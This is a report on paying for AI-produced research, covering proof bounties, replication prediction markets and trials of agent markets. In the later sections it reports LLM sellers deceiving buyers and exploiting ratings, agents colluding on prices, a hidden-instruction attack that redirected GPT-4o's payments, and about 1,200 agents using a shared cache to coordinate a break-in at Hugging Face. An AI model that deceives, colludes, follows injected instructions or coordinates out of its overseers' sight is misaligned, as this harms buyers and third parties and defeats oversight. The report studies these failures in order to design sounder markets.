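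On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 mathematics problems, of which its model solved 63% completely and another 27% in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics.

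Erdős's rewards would not have paid for this work. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each complete solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier agent that resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each success cost about $12,000. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the nine unambiguously resolved, which would raise the figure to about $26,000.

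### Bounties for machine-checked proofs

Newer markets pay for Lean proofs. Conjectures.io, which runs on the cryptocurrency network Bittensor, lists about 300 problems on its page *Open problems* and gives the exact statement to be proved for each. Many carry the same $6,720 bounty, regardless of difficulty. One of these is problem 3, which asks whether a set of whole numbers whose reciprocals add up to infinity must contain arbitrarily long evenly spaced sequences. Erdős offered $5,000 for it, one of his largest rewards. Uniform bounties encourage sellers to try the easiest problems first, whereas sellers could at least see from Erdős's prices which problems he most wanted solved.

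A bounty of this kind also illustrates the cost of open entry when checking is free. Suppose each attempt costs $300 and has a 10% chance of success, and every successful seller is equally likely to be first.

| Sellers who try | Chance that someone succeeds | Total spending | Average profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $300 | $372 |
| 5 | 41% | $1,500 | $250 |
| 10 | 65% | $3,000 | $138 |
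| 19 | 86% | $5,700 | $6 |
| 30 | 96% | $9,000 | −$85 |

Sellers have a reason to enter until there are 19 of them. A single owner who made up to 19 attempts, stopping at the first success, would have the same 86% chance of a proof but spend only about $2,600 on average. Anything the sellers spend beyond that is duplication. If they all use the same model, their attempts are likely to fail together, so the chance of a proof will be lower than 86%.

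Operators could reduce duplication by showing who is working on what. Left to Solve, a site where people point their own agents at open problems, shows the agents at work and keeps a "graveyard" of rejected attempts and why each was rejected. It lists 57,410 problems but has Lean statements for only 1,939 (about 3%). Checking solutions to those takes almost no effort, but for the rest somebody first has to write and review a formal statement.

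Setting the right price is also hard while AI models improve so quickly. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models $300 for each of their 68 problems. The best model solved 3% and the others solved none. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records that OpenAI's October release solved many of the same problems soon afterwards. A buyer who had offered a large bounty in September might have got the same proof free by waiting a month.

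### What the Clay Institute pays for

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, adopted in 2018, a solution must first appear in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or in another publication that the institute approves. At least two years must then pass, and the solution must have gained general acceptance among mathematicians. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed study, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts in the field, but makes the final decision itself. It can share the prize with someone whose earlier work the solution depended on. If it cannot settle who deserves the credit, it may pay nobody.

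The institute does not accept submissions because it believes a plausible solution to such a famous problem would be impossible to miss. This protects it from the flood of reports that overwhelmed software maintainers, but it leaves the first round of checking to journals. Few buyers could copy this rule, because most useful findings can easily go unnoticed.

These rules now apply to proofs by AI. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof checked in Lean, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute replied in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that its process was "deliberately unhurried".

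On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that it was released as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper. The organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the next day. Even if a journal had published the proof at once, the institute could not have paid before November 2028.

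In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the institute acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal checking was much less developed, but said the principles behind them, correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", remain valid. It called the announcement historic and said it would follow "the struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the proof.

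In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could be fully certain it was correct. The objection about certainty is weak, because Lean has checked every step and experts have endorsed the result. The objection about understanding is stronger, because mathematicians value a proof partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and those are hard to extract from 17 million lines of code.

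A buyer who only needs to know whether a statement is true can pay as soon as the checker accepts the proof. A buyer who also wants to understand why it is true could pay half at that point and the other half for an explanation that independent mathematicians can follow. The second payment would require human judges and a wait, much as the Clay prize does.

### What racing does to quality

Scientists also compete to publish first. Tomašev and colleagues describe science as an implicit economy in which researchers exchange effort for priority and reputation. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein examined how this competition affects the quality of research. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes of large molecules, because it records objective measures of each structure's quality.

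Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each protein structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew beforehand. The most promising structures drew more competing teams, and those teams finished sooner and did lower-quality work. The pattern was weaker among scientists at large publicly funded centres, who had less need to publish first. This suggests that racing lowered quality, and that the pattern did not arise only because promising molecules are harder to study. A working-paper version put the cost of improving the rushed structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank opened in 1971.

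In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that even teams who lost a race received about 80% as many citations as the winners, so the race was not winner-take-all. Suppose another month of work would make a finding 5% more valuable, and a rival has a 10% chance of publishing in that month. If second place earns 80% of the reward, waiting raises the average reward by about 3%. If second place earns nothing, as with most bounties, waiting lowers it by about 5%, so the scientist should publish now.

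A rushed proof that passes a machine check is still correct, though it may lack a readable explanation. Rushing is riskier for laboratory findings, because a hurried trial may pass one replication by luck. A buyer can reduce the pressure to rush by treating all results that arrive within a set period as simultaneous and paying according to quality. Some journals already do something similar. *PLOS Biology*, for example, will consider a paper on its merits for six months after a rival publishes the same finding.

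### Paying once the value is clear

Some findings prove important only years after publication, and no buyer could have described them in advance. Retroactive funders pay for such work once its value is clear. Researchers still need money at the start, so some proposals add impact certificates, which entitle their holder to a claim on any later reward. If a funder is expected to pay $100,000 for a valuable result, and an investor thinks a project has a 5% chance of producing one, the investor could pay up to $5,000 now for the whole certificate.

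Paul Christiano and Katja Grace bought certificates for small sums in 2015. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network that rewards work useful to its users, has run the largest experiments with retroactive payment. Its first round, in 2021, divided $1 million among 58 projects. The third, which ended in January 2024, gave 501 projects 30 million of the network's tokens, then worth roughly $100 million.

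In the third round, fewer than 150 voters also had to judge more than 600 projects, too many for anyone to examine closely, and well-known projects have an advantage when voters are short of time. In the next round, Optimism asked voters to choose measures of impact, such as how many people used a project, and divided the money with a formula based on those measures. This reduced the reading, but paying for measured use gives projects a reason to inflate it. A research market that paid by citations or downloads would have the same problem, especially if agents could cite and download each other's work.

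Certificates have another weakness when research can do harm. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of earning a $100,000 reward and a 10% chance of causing $500,000 of damage. On average it does $40,000 more harm than good, but its certificate is still worth $10,000 because its price cannot fall below zero. To deter such projects, the funder would have to judge what they might have caused as well as what they did, or require a deposit before the work begins.

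## Can betting markets tell which findings will replicate?

A funder that can't wait years to see what a finding is worth could use a forecast instead. In a replication market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a study replicates, or contracts that pay $1 if it does not. If a "replicates" contract sells for 70 cents, the traders put the chance of replication at about 70%. *Replication Markets* (2020) points out that a single replication is only a proxy for the truth. Organisers therefore typically require the new study to have a better chance of detecting a real effect than the original had.

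### How a market maker sets the price

An ordinary market needs a seller for every buyer, and few people may want to bet on whether compound K slows mould. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone who disagrees with it. A sponsor, such as the buyer of the research, covers its losses. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), traders in such a market are in effect taking turns at a logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ earns

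b × ln(p′ / p) if the study replicates, and

b × ln((1 − p′) / (1 − p)) if it fails,

where the sponsor chooses b.

Suppose b is $100 and the price is 0.5. A trader who gives compound K an 80% chance of replicating buys "replicates" contracts until the price reaches 0.8. That takes about 139 contracts, which cost about $92 because each costs slightly more than the last. If K replicates, the contracts pay $139 and the trader makes $47. If K doesn't replicate, the trader loses $92. The trader's expected gain is $19, compared with $17 from stopping at 0.7 and $15 from going on to 0.9, so it does best by moving the price to the probability it believes. It also pays in advance, so it cannot escape a loss by abandoning its account.

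If a second trader then lowers the price to 0.6, that trader loses $29 if K replicates and makes $69 if K fails. The sponsor pays the two traders a total of $18 if K replicates and keeps $22 if it fails. By the formula in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010), the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69, however many people trade. A larger b makes the price harder to move but raises this maximum loss in proportion.

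### How well researchers have predicted replications

Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets on psychology findings in 2012 and 2014 and published the results in 2015. Three more replication projects later ran markets. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the data from all four projects. All four used Hanson's market maker and mostly recruited academics. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added a set of classic psychology studies. In each project, participants also gave their own probabilities in a survey before trading.

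The table counts a forecast as right if it was at least 50% and the finding replicated, or below 50% and the finding failed.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% | 67% |
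| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% | 86% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 0.63 | 73% | 66% |
| Classic psychology (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 28 | 57% | 0.70 | 64% | 64% |

The markets predicted replication better than a coin toss would, but their advantage over the surveys in the pooled data could be due to chance. Market prices were closer to the outcomes on average, with an error of 0.38 compared with 0.42 for the surveys. The surveys did nearly as well without paying for accuracy, so such payment may matter little when forecasters have no stake in the claim. Sellers do have a stake, so these results do not show that an unpaid survey would keep them honest.

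Traders were also too optimistic. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated, but about a third of those they expected to replicate failed. Some of the findings that failed may still be true, because the replications in two of the projects were not large enough to reliably detect an effect much smaller than the original reported.

A simple rule based on the original p-value does about as well as the traders. In the pooled data, findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated 74% of the time, and the others 28%. These rates imply that predicting success only for p-values of 0.005 or less would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. Prices did contain more information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the rule. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19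 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts on 29 replications. A p-value rule was right 76% of the time, the average survey answer 72% and the final market price 69%, so the rule got only one or two more studies right than the other methods.

The largest project was SCORE, which DARPA funded to find faster ways of judging research. Its teams sampled claims from 3,900 social-science papers and tried to replicate findings from 164 of them. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of these replicated. One set of forecasters used markets and paid surveys, while another discussed each claim in small groups and combined the members' estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with the results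 of 37 replications. The median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups. With so few replications, a 95% interval for the markets' accuracy runs from about 57% to 85%.

### Markets with artificial traders

Programs can trade on thousands of papers a week, which people cannot do. In 2022 Sarah Rajtmajer and colleagues reported an artificial market that was right 89.4% of the time. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022) explains that this figure covers only about a third of the test papers, because the agents would not trade on the rest. If a buyer tossed a coin for those, overall accuracy would be about 63%.

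Each agent represents a past study whose replication result is known. It compares a new paper with that study on 41 features, such as the reported statistics, the authors' records and the journal. If the two are similar enough, the agent bets that the new paper will turn out the same way; otherwise, it abstains. Abstaining is useful if the buyer can send the papers without bets to people, but it does not save much work if two-thirds of all the papers need human attention.

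Later tests were disappointing. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues report that SCORE's three automated systems, one of which used artificial markets, could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that failed (*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, 2026). Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues trained agents on 402 past replications and tested them on 30 new ones (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). The artificial market priced every finding between 0.61 and 0.76, so it predicted that all 30 would replicate, but only 17 did.

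Chakravorti and colleagues also let researchers trade alongside the agents. This reduced the average error in four of six fields, but the mixed markets were right on only 16 of 30 findings. Markets with only people covered 15 of those findings and were right on nine, compared with eight for the agent-only markets and seven for the mixed ones.

### Can language models do better?

A language model may appear to predict a replication when the result was already in its training data. In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025), models played the participants in 14 studies from Many Labs 2. The simulated experiments usually failed where the human replications had failed, and succeeded for some of the findings that had replicated. But the human results had been public since 2018, so the models' training data may have included them.

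The Center for Open Science ran a public contest with a better control. In the first round, teams submitted their forecasts before the replication results were published, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 1 Results Round 2 Opportunity*. Teams could use any automated method, so the contest does not isolate what language models contribute. The organisers scored forecasts by their average squared error, or Brier score. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

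| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of the highest-rated fifth | Replication rate of the lowest-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the lowest-rated fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Teams in the second round could train on the outcomes of the first, which may explain part of the improvement. The third round used health-behaviour studies from a different project. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that the forecasts still separated strong claims from weak ones, but the most confident forecasts were much too high. The replication rate was 46%, and teams may have expected rates like the 52% and 55% of the earlier rounds.

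The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* (2026) says the organisers would consider automated forecasts a workable way to assess research only if they consistently scored below 0.20. The human markets that Chandrashekar and colleagues ran scored 0.22 on a different set of studies, so people do not clearly meet that standard either.

A language model can also reanalyse a study's original data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), models reached the original conclusion in 80% of the 169 studies for which they produced an estimate. Reanalysis is a useful check for mistakes, but it cannot show whether the effect will appear in new data. SCORE's researchers found that measures of credibility were only weakly related.

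### Choosing which claims to replicate

Even imperfect forecasts could help a buyer with a small budget decide which results to replicate. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested this in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each, or about $200 per experiment, to bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. They then replicated the 12 experiments with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. They also replicated two chosen at random from the other 17, so that traders had a reason to bet accurately on every study. Ten of the top 12 replicated (83%), compared with four of the bottom 12 (33%).

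These results depend on what counts as successful replication. The traders bet on whether the new study would find a significant effect in the same direction. Holzmeister and colleagues also checked whether the new effect differed significantly from the original one. It did for six of the top 12 findings and only three of the bottom 12, partly because a small, imprecise original study is hard to contradict. A market's contract therefore has to define replication in the way that matters to the buyer.

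Suppose a buyer has 70 AI-made claims and can afford 20 replications at $4,000 each. If forecasts sorted the claims as well as this market did, testing the 20 rated most likely to replicate would confirm about 17, compared with about 11 for a random 20 at a 54% replication rate. Choosing by forecast instead of at random would cut the cost per confirmed finding from about $7,400 to $4,800.

But a test is worth most when it might change the buyer's decision. Suppose acting on a true claim earns $20,000 and acting on a false one loses $20,000. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true, the buyer would act on it anyway, and a perfect test would add only $2,000 on average. At 50%, the test would add $10,000. A $4,000 replication is worth buying only for claims with a 20% to 80% chance of being true. Because the human markets were too optimistic, a buyer should be more willing to skip a test when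 the price is very low than when it is very high.

The operator would still have to audit some claims at random, so that sellers cannot predict which ones it will check.

### Thin markets and interested traders

The markets that Gordon and colleagues studied averaged 76 trades each. On average, 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour, so a market can close quickly, but it still needs informed traders. At 76 trades per claim, 10,000 claims would need 760,000 trades. AI agents could supply them. However, *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the agents are copies of one model, their agreement should count as one source.

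When a market has few traders, a seller can raise the price of its own claim. Suppose other traders have lowered the price to 0.2, which is accurate, and b is $100. Raising it to 0.8 costs the seller $83 on average, which is worthwhile if a high price leads to a $5,000 sale. Another trader could expect to make $83 by pushing the price back down, but with so few traders, there may be nobody to do it. To make the manipulation cost $5,000, the sponsor would have to set b at about $6,000, and the sponsor could then lose up to $4,200, which is more than the cost of the replication.

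Higher stakes also give anyone who can influence the replication more reason to rig it. If b is $6,000 and the price is 0.8, a laboratory could bet on failure until the price falls to 0.05, run the replication badly, and win about $9,300. A seller could also bet against its own false claim and use the winnings to replace its lost stake. Chandrashekar and colleagues excluded people involved in the replications from trading and asked applicants about inside information. In a market of AI agents, enforcing such a ban would require verifying who owns each account, since a laboratory could trade through another one. The operator could also choose the laboratory after trading closes, so that no trader knows who will run the replication.

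### Will forecasts work for papers written by agents?

All of these markets covered research by people, and much of what forecasters rely on may be less informative for an agent's paper. A p-value below 0.005 is a good sign when each study takes months, but an agent that can run studies for $5 each could get such a p-value by chance for about $1,000. The authors' records and the journal's standing, which the artificial traders use, may be missing or uninformative. A seller could also rewrite a paper until an AI forecaster rated it highly.

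Forecasts have done poorly in some unfamiliar settings. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 participants showed little ability to predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses, where they had no original p-values to guide them. Marcoci and colleagues put the accuracy of those forecasts at 50%. They also cite a survey about five mouse studies in cancer research, none of which replicated. Experts in that survey were right only 30% of the time about whether the effect would be significant.

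A buyer could measure how accurate forecasts are for agents' papers by forecasting 100 randomly chosen claims and replicating them all. This would estimate accuracy to within about nine percentage points. It would cost $400,000 for laboratory claims at $4,000 each, but far less for machine-learning experiments that a computer can rerun. The buyer would have to repeat the test as agents changed, because sellers would learn which features of a paper raised its forecast.

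## What have trials of agent markets found?

The forecasting markets tested so far covered research by people. A few groups have let AI agents, or formulas standing in for them, trade under chosen payment rules. None of these trials paid sellers real money for research findings. Most used play money, lasted a few days or a few dozen rounds, and ran on one to five language models. A rule that worked under these conditions might fail once the agents' owners have real income at stake and months to look for loopholes.

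### A price that depends on a scoring rule

In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a market for fine-tuned models, which are language models trained further on particular texts. A buyer who wants a model that writes in a certain style can save computing time by starting from one that already writes similarly. Sellers describe their model's style as a list of numbers and may misstate it to attract buyers. The platform runs each model on hidden prompts and measures the style of the output. For each sale, it pays the listed price plus or minus an adjustment set by a quadratic scoring rule that compares the claimed style with the measured one.

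Under the default settings, an honest seller with a listed price of $100 receives about $160 per sale. A seller whose claim bears no relation to its model receives about $88. Filling an order costs about $87, so the honest seller makes $73 per sale and the other makes $1. A smaller misstatement that costs the seller $12 per sale reduces the profit to $61, but the seller still comes out ahead if the claim attracts over 20% more buyers. Shen and colleagues prove that honesty is a seller's best choice only when no misstatement brings in enough extra sales to cover the lost payments.

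The simulation had 50 sellers and 500 buyers, and 40% of the sellers shifted their claims towards the style that some buyer wanted. The table compares seven arrangements. An error of 0 means that every claim was accurate.

| Arrangement | Average error in claims | Buyers' benefit, as a share of the best possible | Sellers who avoided a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No market | – | 0% | – |
| Buyers rely on sellers' claims | 0.424 | 85.5% | 96.3% |
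| Auction | 0.364 | 92.2% | 99.3% |
| Platform sets prices by estimated value | 0.294 | 90.4% | 100% |
| Platform checks style, flat payment | 0.147 | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| Platform checks style, scoring-rule payment | 0.015 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Buyers know the true style | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The simulation is weak evidence that a scoring rule would make real sellers honest. The rule seems to have almost eliminated misreporting, but the sellers were formulas, and Shen and colleagues assumed that they would misreport less when the score counted for more. At the default weight, this assumption alone reduces the intensity of misreporting by 70%. The assumption does not explain the whole result, because in a separate test the error was only 0.014 even when the score had no weight.

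Most of the benefit to buyers came from checking. In tests that removed one part of the design at a time, checking without the score gave buyers 95.9% of the best possible benefit, and adding the score raised this to 96.3%. Checking also has to be hard to manipulate. When sellers fully controlled what the platform measured, the buyers' benefit fell to 68.9%, less than they got by trusting the claims.

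A smaller test used real models. The researchers used each method to choose one of eight fine-tuned models as the starting point for a buyer's task, then counted the training steps needed to reach a set quality. The average was 400 steps when the choice relied on sellers' claims, 380 with checking and a flat payment, and 366 with the scoring rule. The reduction from 400 to 366 is 8.5%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 16%.

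### Stakes when language models do the selling

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of stake in a market where GPT-4o played every buyer and seller. Sellers chose whether to make a high- or low-quality product and which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's past ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

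In one version of the market, only the ratings discouraged lying. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, which is money held in escrow. If a buyer successfully challenges the advertised quality, the seller loses the escrow and the buyer receives it, minus a fixed fee for the challenge. Sellers exploited weaknesses in the ratings system, and warrants reduced the deception. Warrants also kept the market's total benefit higher and steadier when the researchers sent sellers messages about financial trouble. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers in which warrants also reduced cheating and raised honest sellers' profits.

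Each challenge in this market cost a small fee and produced the right answer. But a research buyer who has to pay $4,000 for a replication would challenge a result only if the escrow were more than $4,000.

Yang and colleagues investigated why agents running online shops lied less when lying lost them sales and they received a reminder after each fall in reputation. An unrelated note sent at the same moments did not have the same effect, so the agents were not just reacting to receiving a message. The result held for all four models tested.

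### Buyers who set the final price

In *Diagon*, the buyer can withhold up to half of the agreed price after seeing the work. The market ran for 24 rounds with 25 agents, five from each of five small or low-cost models. The agents bought and sold 234 kinds of task, including data analysis, database queries and document editing. These tasks are closer to research assistance than to selling findings. Established tests gave each piece of work a true score, which was hidden from the buyer.

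After subtracting computing costs, trade produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as having each agent do its own work. But for 14% of the adequate work, buyers paid less than 95% of the bid. They could recognise excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below half marks, payment was only weakly correlated with quality (0.16).

Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce these disputes. Agents that paid more generously as buyers tended to end up richer, perhaps because they benefited from a reputation for fairness. But the agents came from only five models, so it may also be that the better models were both fairer and more profitable.

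Some changes to the rules had unexpected effects. When agents could see which model a trading partner used, they traded mostly within their own model family, and neither quality nor wealth improved. When the market replaced failing agents six times as fast, both quality and wealth fell. Bidding and evaluation cost too much for agents to trade single tasks, so each contract covered ten similar tasks. A market for low-priced research claims would face the same overhead.

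### Bounties for proofs

The trial closest to selling research is *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026). Four agents, two running on OpenAI's Codex and two on Anthropic's Claude, competed for 45,000 simulated dollars in bounties by writing machine-checkable proofs of the results in about 200 pages of a topology textbook. An AI model had translated 393 theorems into formal statements and set each bounty according to the estimated effort of proving the theorem. An agent could pay 10% of a bounty to reserve a theorem for 24 hours and collect the full bounty even if a rival proved it first. Each agent could hold up to ten reservations at once.

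In under three days, the agents added about 102,000 lines of formal mathematics for roughly $150 in subscription costs. They averaged about 39,000 lines a day, compared with 7,000 for a single agent on a similar project. The speed is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group of four agents working without bounties, so it does not show how much the payments helped.

The agents also exposed several faults in the rules:

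- One agent used the wrong version of the proof checker and collected bounties for incorrect theorems. The organisers reset its balance and tightened the checks.
- Another agent, Bob, had nearly finished a proof of 3,716 lines but had no reservations left. A rival replaced it with a complete proof and took the bounty.
- Textbook exercises come without proofs, so the AI badly underestimated the work they needed. One agent wrote 800 lines for a bounty of 10 tokens.
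- Bob proved 11 minor results that a rival used in a major theorem, but nobody had put a bounty on them, so Bob earned nothing for them.

Brown and colleagues barred agents from changing the original definitions, so that nobody could make a theorem easier and claim the money. But one of these definitions, of sine and cosine, was faulty because two constant functions also satisfied it. The agents failed to prove an important theorem about circles, and Brown and colleagues suspect this definition was part of the reason.

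*Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, which Constantine, Pan and Ganesh presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes another market for proofs. Profits and losses determine which agents survive, and the researchers asked whether this produces more profitable groups of agents. They call their findings preliminary, and the abstract gives no figures.

### Auctions within a team

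*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) used payments to organise agents working on the same problem. At each step, the agents that consider themselves suited to the task enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent collects the reward for solving the problem. Suppose three agents bid $10, $30 and $60 in turn for a $100 reward. The first pays $10 to the system and receives $30, the second pays $30 and receives $60, and the third pays $60 and receives $100. All three profit, so money reaches agents whose early steps made the solution possible. Agents that run out of money disappear, and variations on successful and failed agents replace them.

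A team of agents built on a small Llama model averaged 43.9% on a mathematics test, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent with the same model. The headline result, a rise in the team's score from 15.9% to 57.0%, comes from its best run. On a test of open-ended scientific questions, the team averaged 8.5%, compared with 1.8% for a rival method that used the same model.

On a test of financial research, the full system averaged 52.5%, compared with 48.0% without the auction and 26.0% without new agents to replace failed ones. Replacing failed agents mattered much more than the auction. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the teams had only 10 to 17 agents. The researchers still plan to compare teams with single models that use the same amount of computing.

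This system differs from a research market in two important ways. It sets each agent's bid when it creates the agent, rather than letting the agent choose. It also bases the reward on a test with known answers, so no agent can profit by persuading a buyer that a wrong answer is right.

### Two designs without trials

Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, propose a shared board where independently owned agents post models, settings and results. When one agent reproduces another's result, both earn a reward, so the original agent has a reason to document its work. They plan to adjust the rewards automatically using data on how agents respond, but this has not been tested. Oyama and colleagues recognise that the two agents might collude. If each earned $500 for a successful reproduction, an owner with two accounts could collect $1,000 for a made-up result.

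*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) describes a publishing system in which agents sign their papers and attach a record of their reasoning. Parts of the system exist as a prototype, but reputation staking and betting on open questions are only proposals, and Dogah reports no experiments. Each paper's score is based 40% on the author's stated confidence, 35% on the paper's replication record and 25% on the completeness of its reasoning. A paper that nobody has tried to replicate gets half marks for replication.

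This formula rewards overconfidence. An author who claims certainty and supplies complete reasoning scores 0.825 before anyone has tested the paper. An author who states 50% confidence, supplies equally complete reasoning and passes every replication scores only 0.80. Dogah plans to study how agents might manipulate the score.

### Fast offers and collusion

An agent that buys research also has to compare offers, and some models compare them badly. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 businesses in simulated markets for restaurant meals and home repairs. Models that completed purchases accepted the first proposal they received 80% to 100% of the time, without waiting for a better one. Businesses in such a market gain more from answering quickly than from improving their offers. A research seller would likewise gain by sending an untested claim before a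 careful rival finished its experiment.

Agents made worse choices when they saw more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the benefit to customers who used Claude Sonnet 4 as their agent fell from about 1,800 to 600. Some models were also easy to manipulate. Hidden instructions in a business's messages diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to that business, while Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. These models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the large differences between models. Microsoft did not test research purchases, where it is harder to recognise a good offer than when choosing a restaurant.

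Sellers can also cooperate against buyers. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, cite a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues of simulated markets in which competing firms choose how much to produce and can collude by holding back production to keep prices high. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without added rules and in 5.6% when the market enforced them. Written instructions not to collude did not reliably help. Another study they cite found that AI agents can set prices above the competitive level even when they communicate only through the prices themselves. Replication laboratories run by agents might do the same with their fees, even if the operator stopped them from exchanging messages.

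Blocking messages between agents is difficult. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. An operator that needs to keep checkers from seeing each other's verdicts would therefore have to isolate the checkers' computers as well as their accounts.

### Research City

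Asaria and colleagues at the Canadian company Transformer Lab run a simulated research community called Research City, where about ten thousand agents have done research. A few hundred of them are principal investigators, who belong to laboratories. A human "mayor" announces a research topic and a budget, and investigators can submit a proposal or explain why the work is not worth doing. Three AI judges score each proposal for its method, value for money and boldness. The best proposals receive computing credit before the work starts, and each winning investigator then directs about a hundred agents to carry out the project.

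The laboratories have submitted about 150 proposals, and a few tens have become projects. The first topic was improving the initial training of language models. Several laboratories studied "growing" a large model from a smaller trained one. The first found a small gain but could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count. A second laboratory rebuilt the experiment, counted that computing, and still found that growing reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages and did not all agree. The mayor has since announced a new round of grants to settle the question.

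This disagreement is a good sign for the checking process, because a single laboratory would probably have reported the 30% saving as settled. It also means the community's main result is still uncertain. No outsiders have reviewed the papers, and Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the community with other ways of organising agents that use the same amount of computing.

The trial revealed other problems. One small call attracted nearly a hundred proposals, because writing one takes an agent almost no effort. The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other judges did on a 100-point scale, either because bold proposals were rare or because the judge was too harsh. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited its results.

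### Grants or payment for results?

Asaria and colleagues favour grants because computing is scarce and nobody knows in advance which questions will be productive. Competing proposals pool scattered knowledge about this before anyone spends the money. A grant also does not depend on the outcome, so a laboratory loses no credit by reporting that an idea failed. Research City's papers include a failed prediction and two remedies for bias that did not work. Asaria and colleagues also cite evidence from the life sciences that long-term funding that tolerates failure leads to more novel work.

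Oyama and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that science rarely rewards people for sharing their methods or repeating others' work. Paying for successful reproductions makes both profitable. It also means funders don't have to predict which proposals will succeed. AI judges may predict this badly, since AI reviewers have accepted papers about experiments that never took place.

The careful seller spends $3,000 on a claim and the careless one spends $200, so a cash grant of $4,000 leaves them with $1,000 and $3,800 respectively. In Research City, grants can only buy computing and unspent credit returns to the common pool, so the careless seller gains nothing by spending less. The careful seller gains only a better chance of future grants. If the buyer instead pays $5,000 after a successful replication, the careful seller earns slightly more per claim than the careless one.

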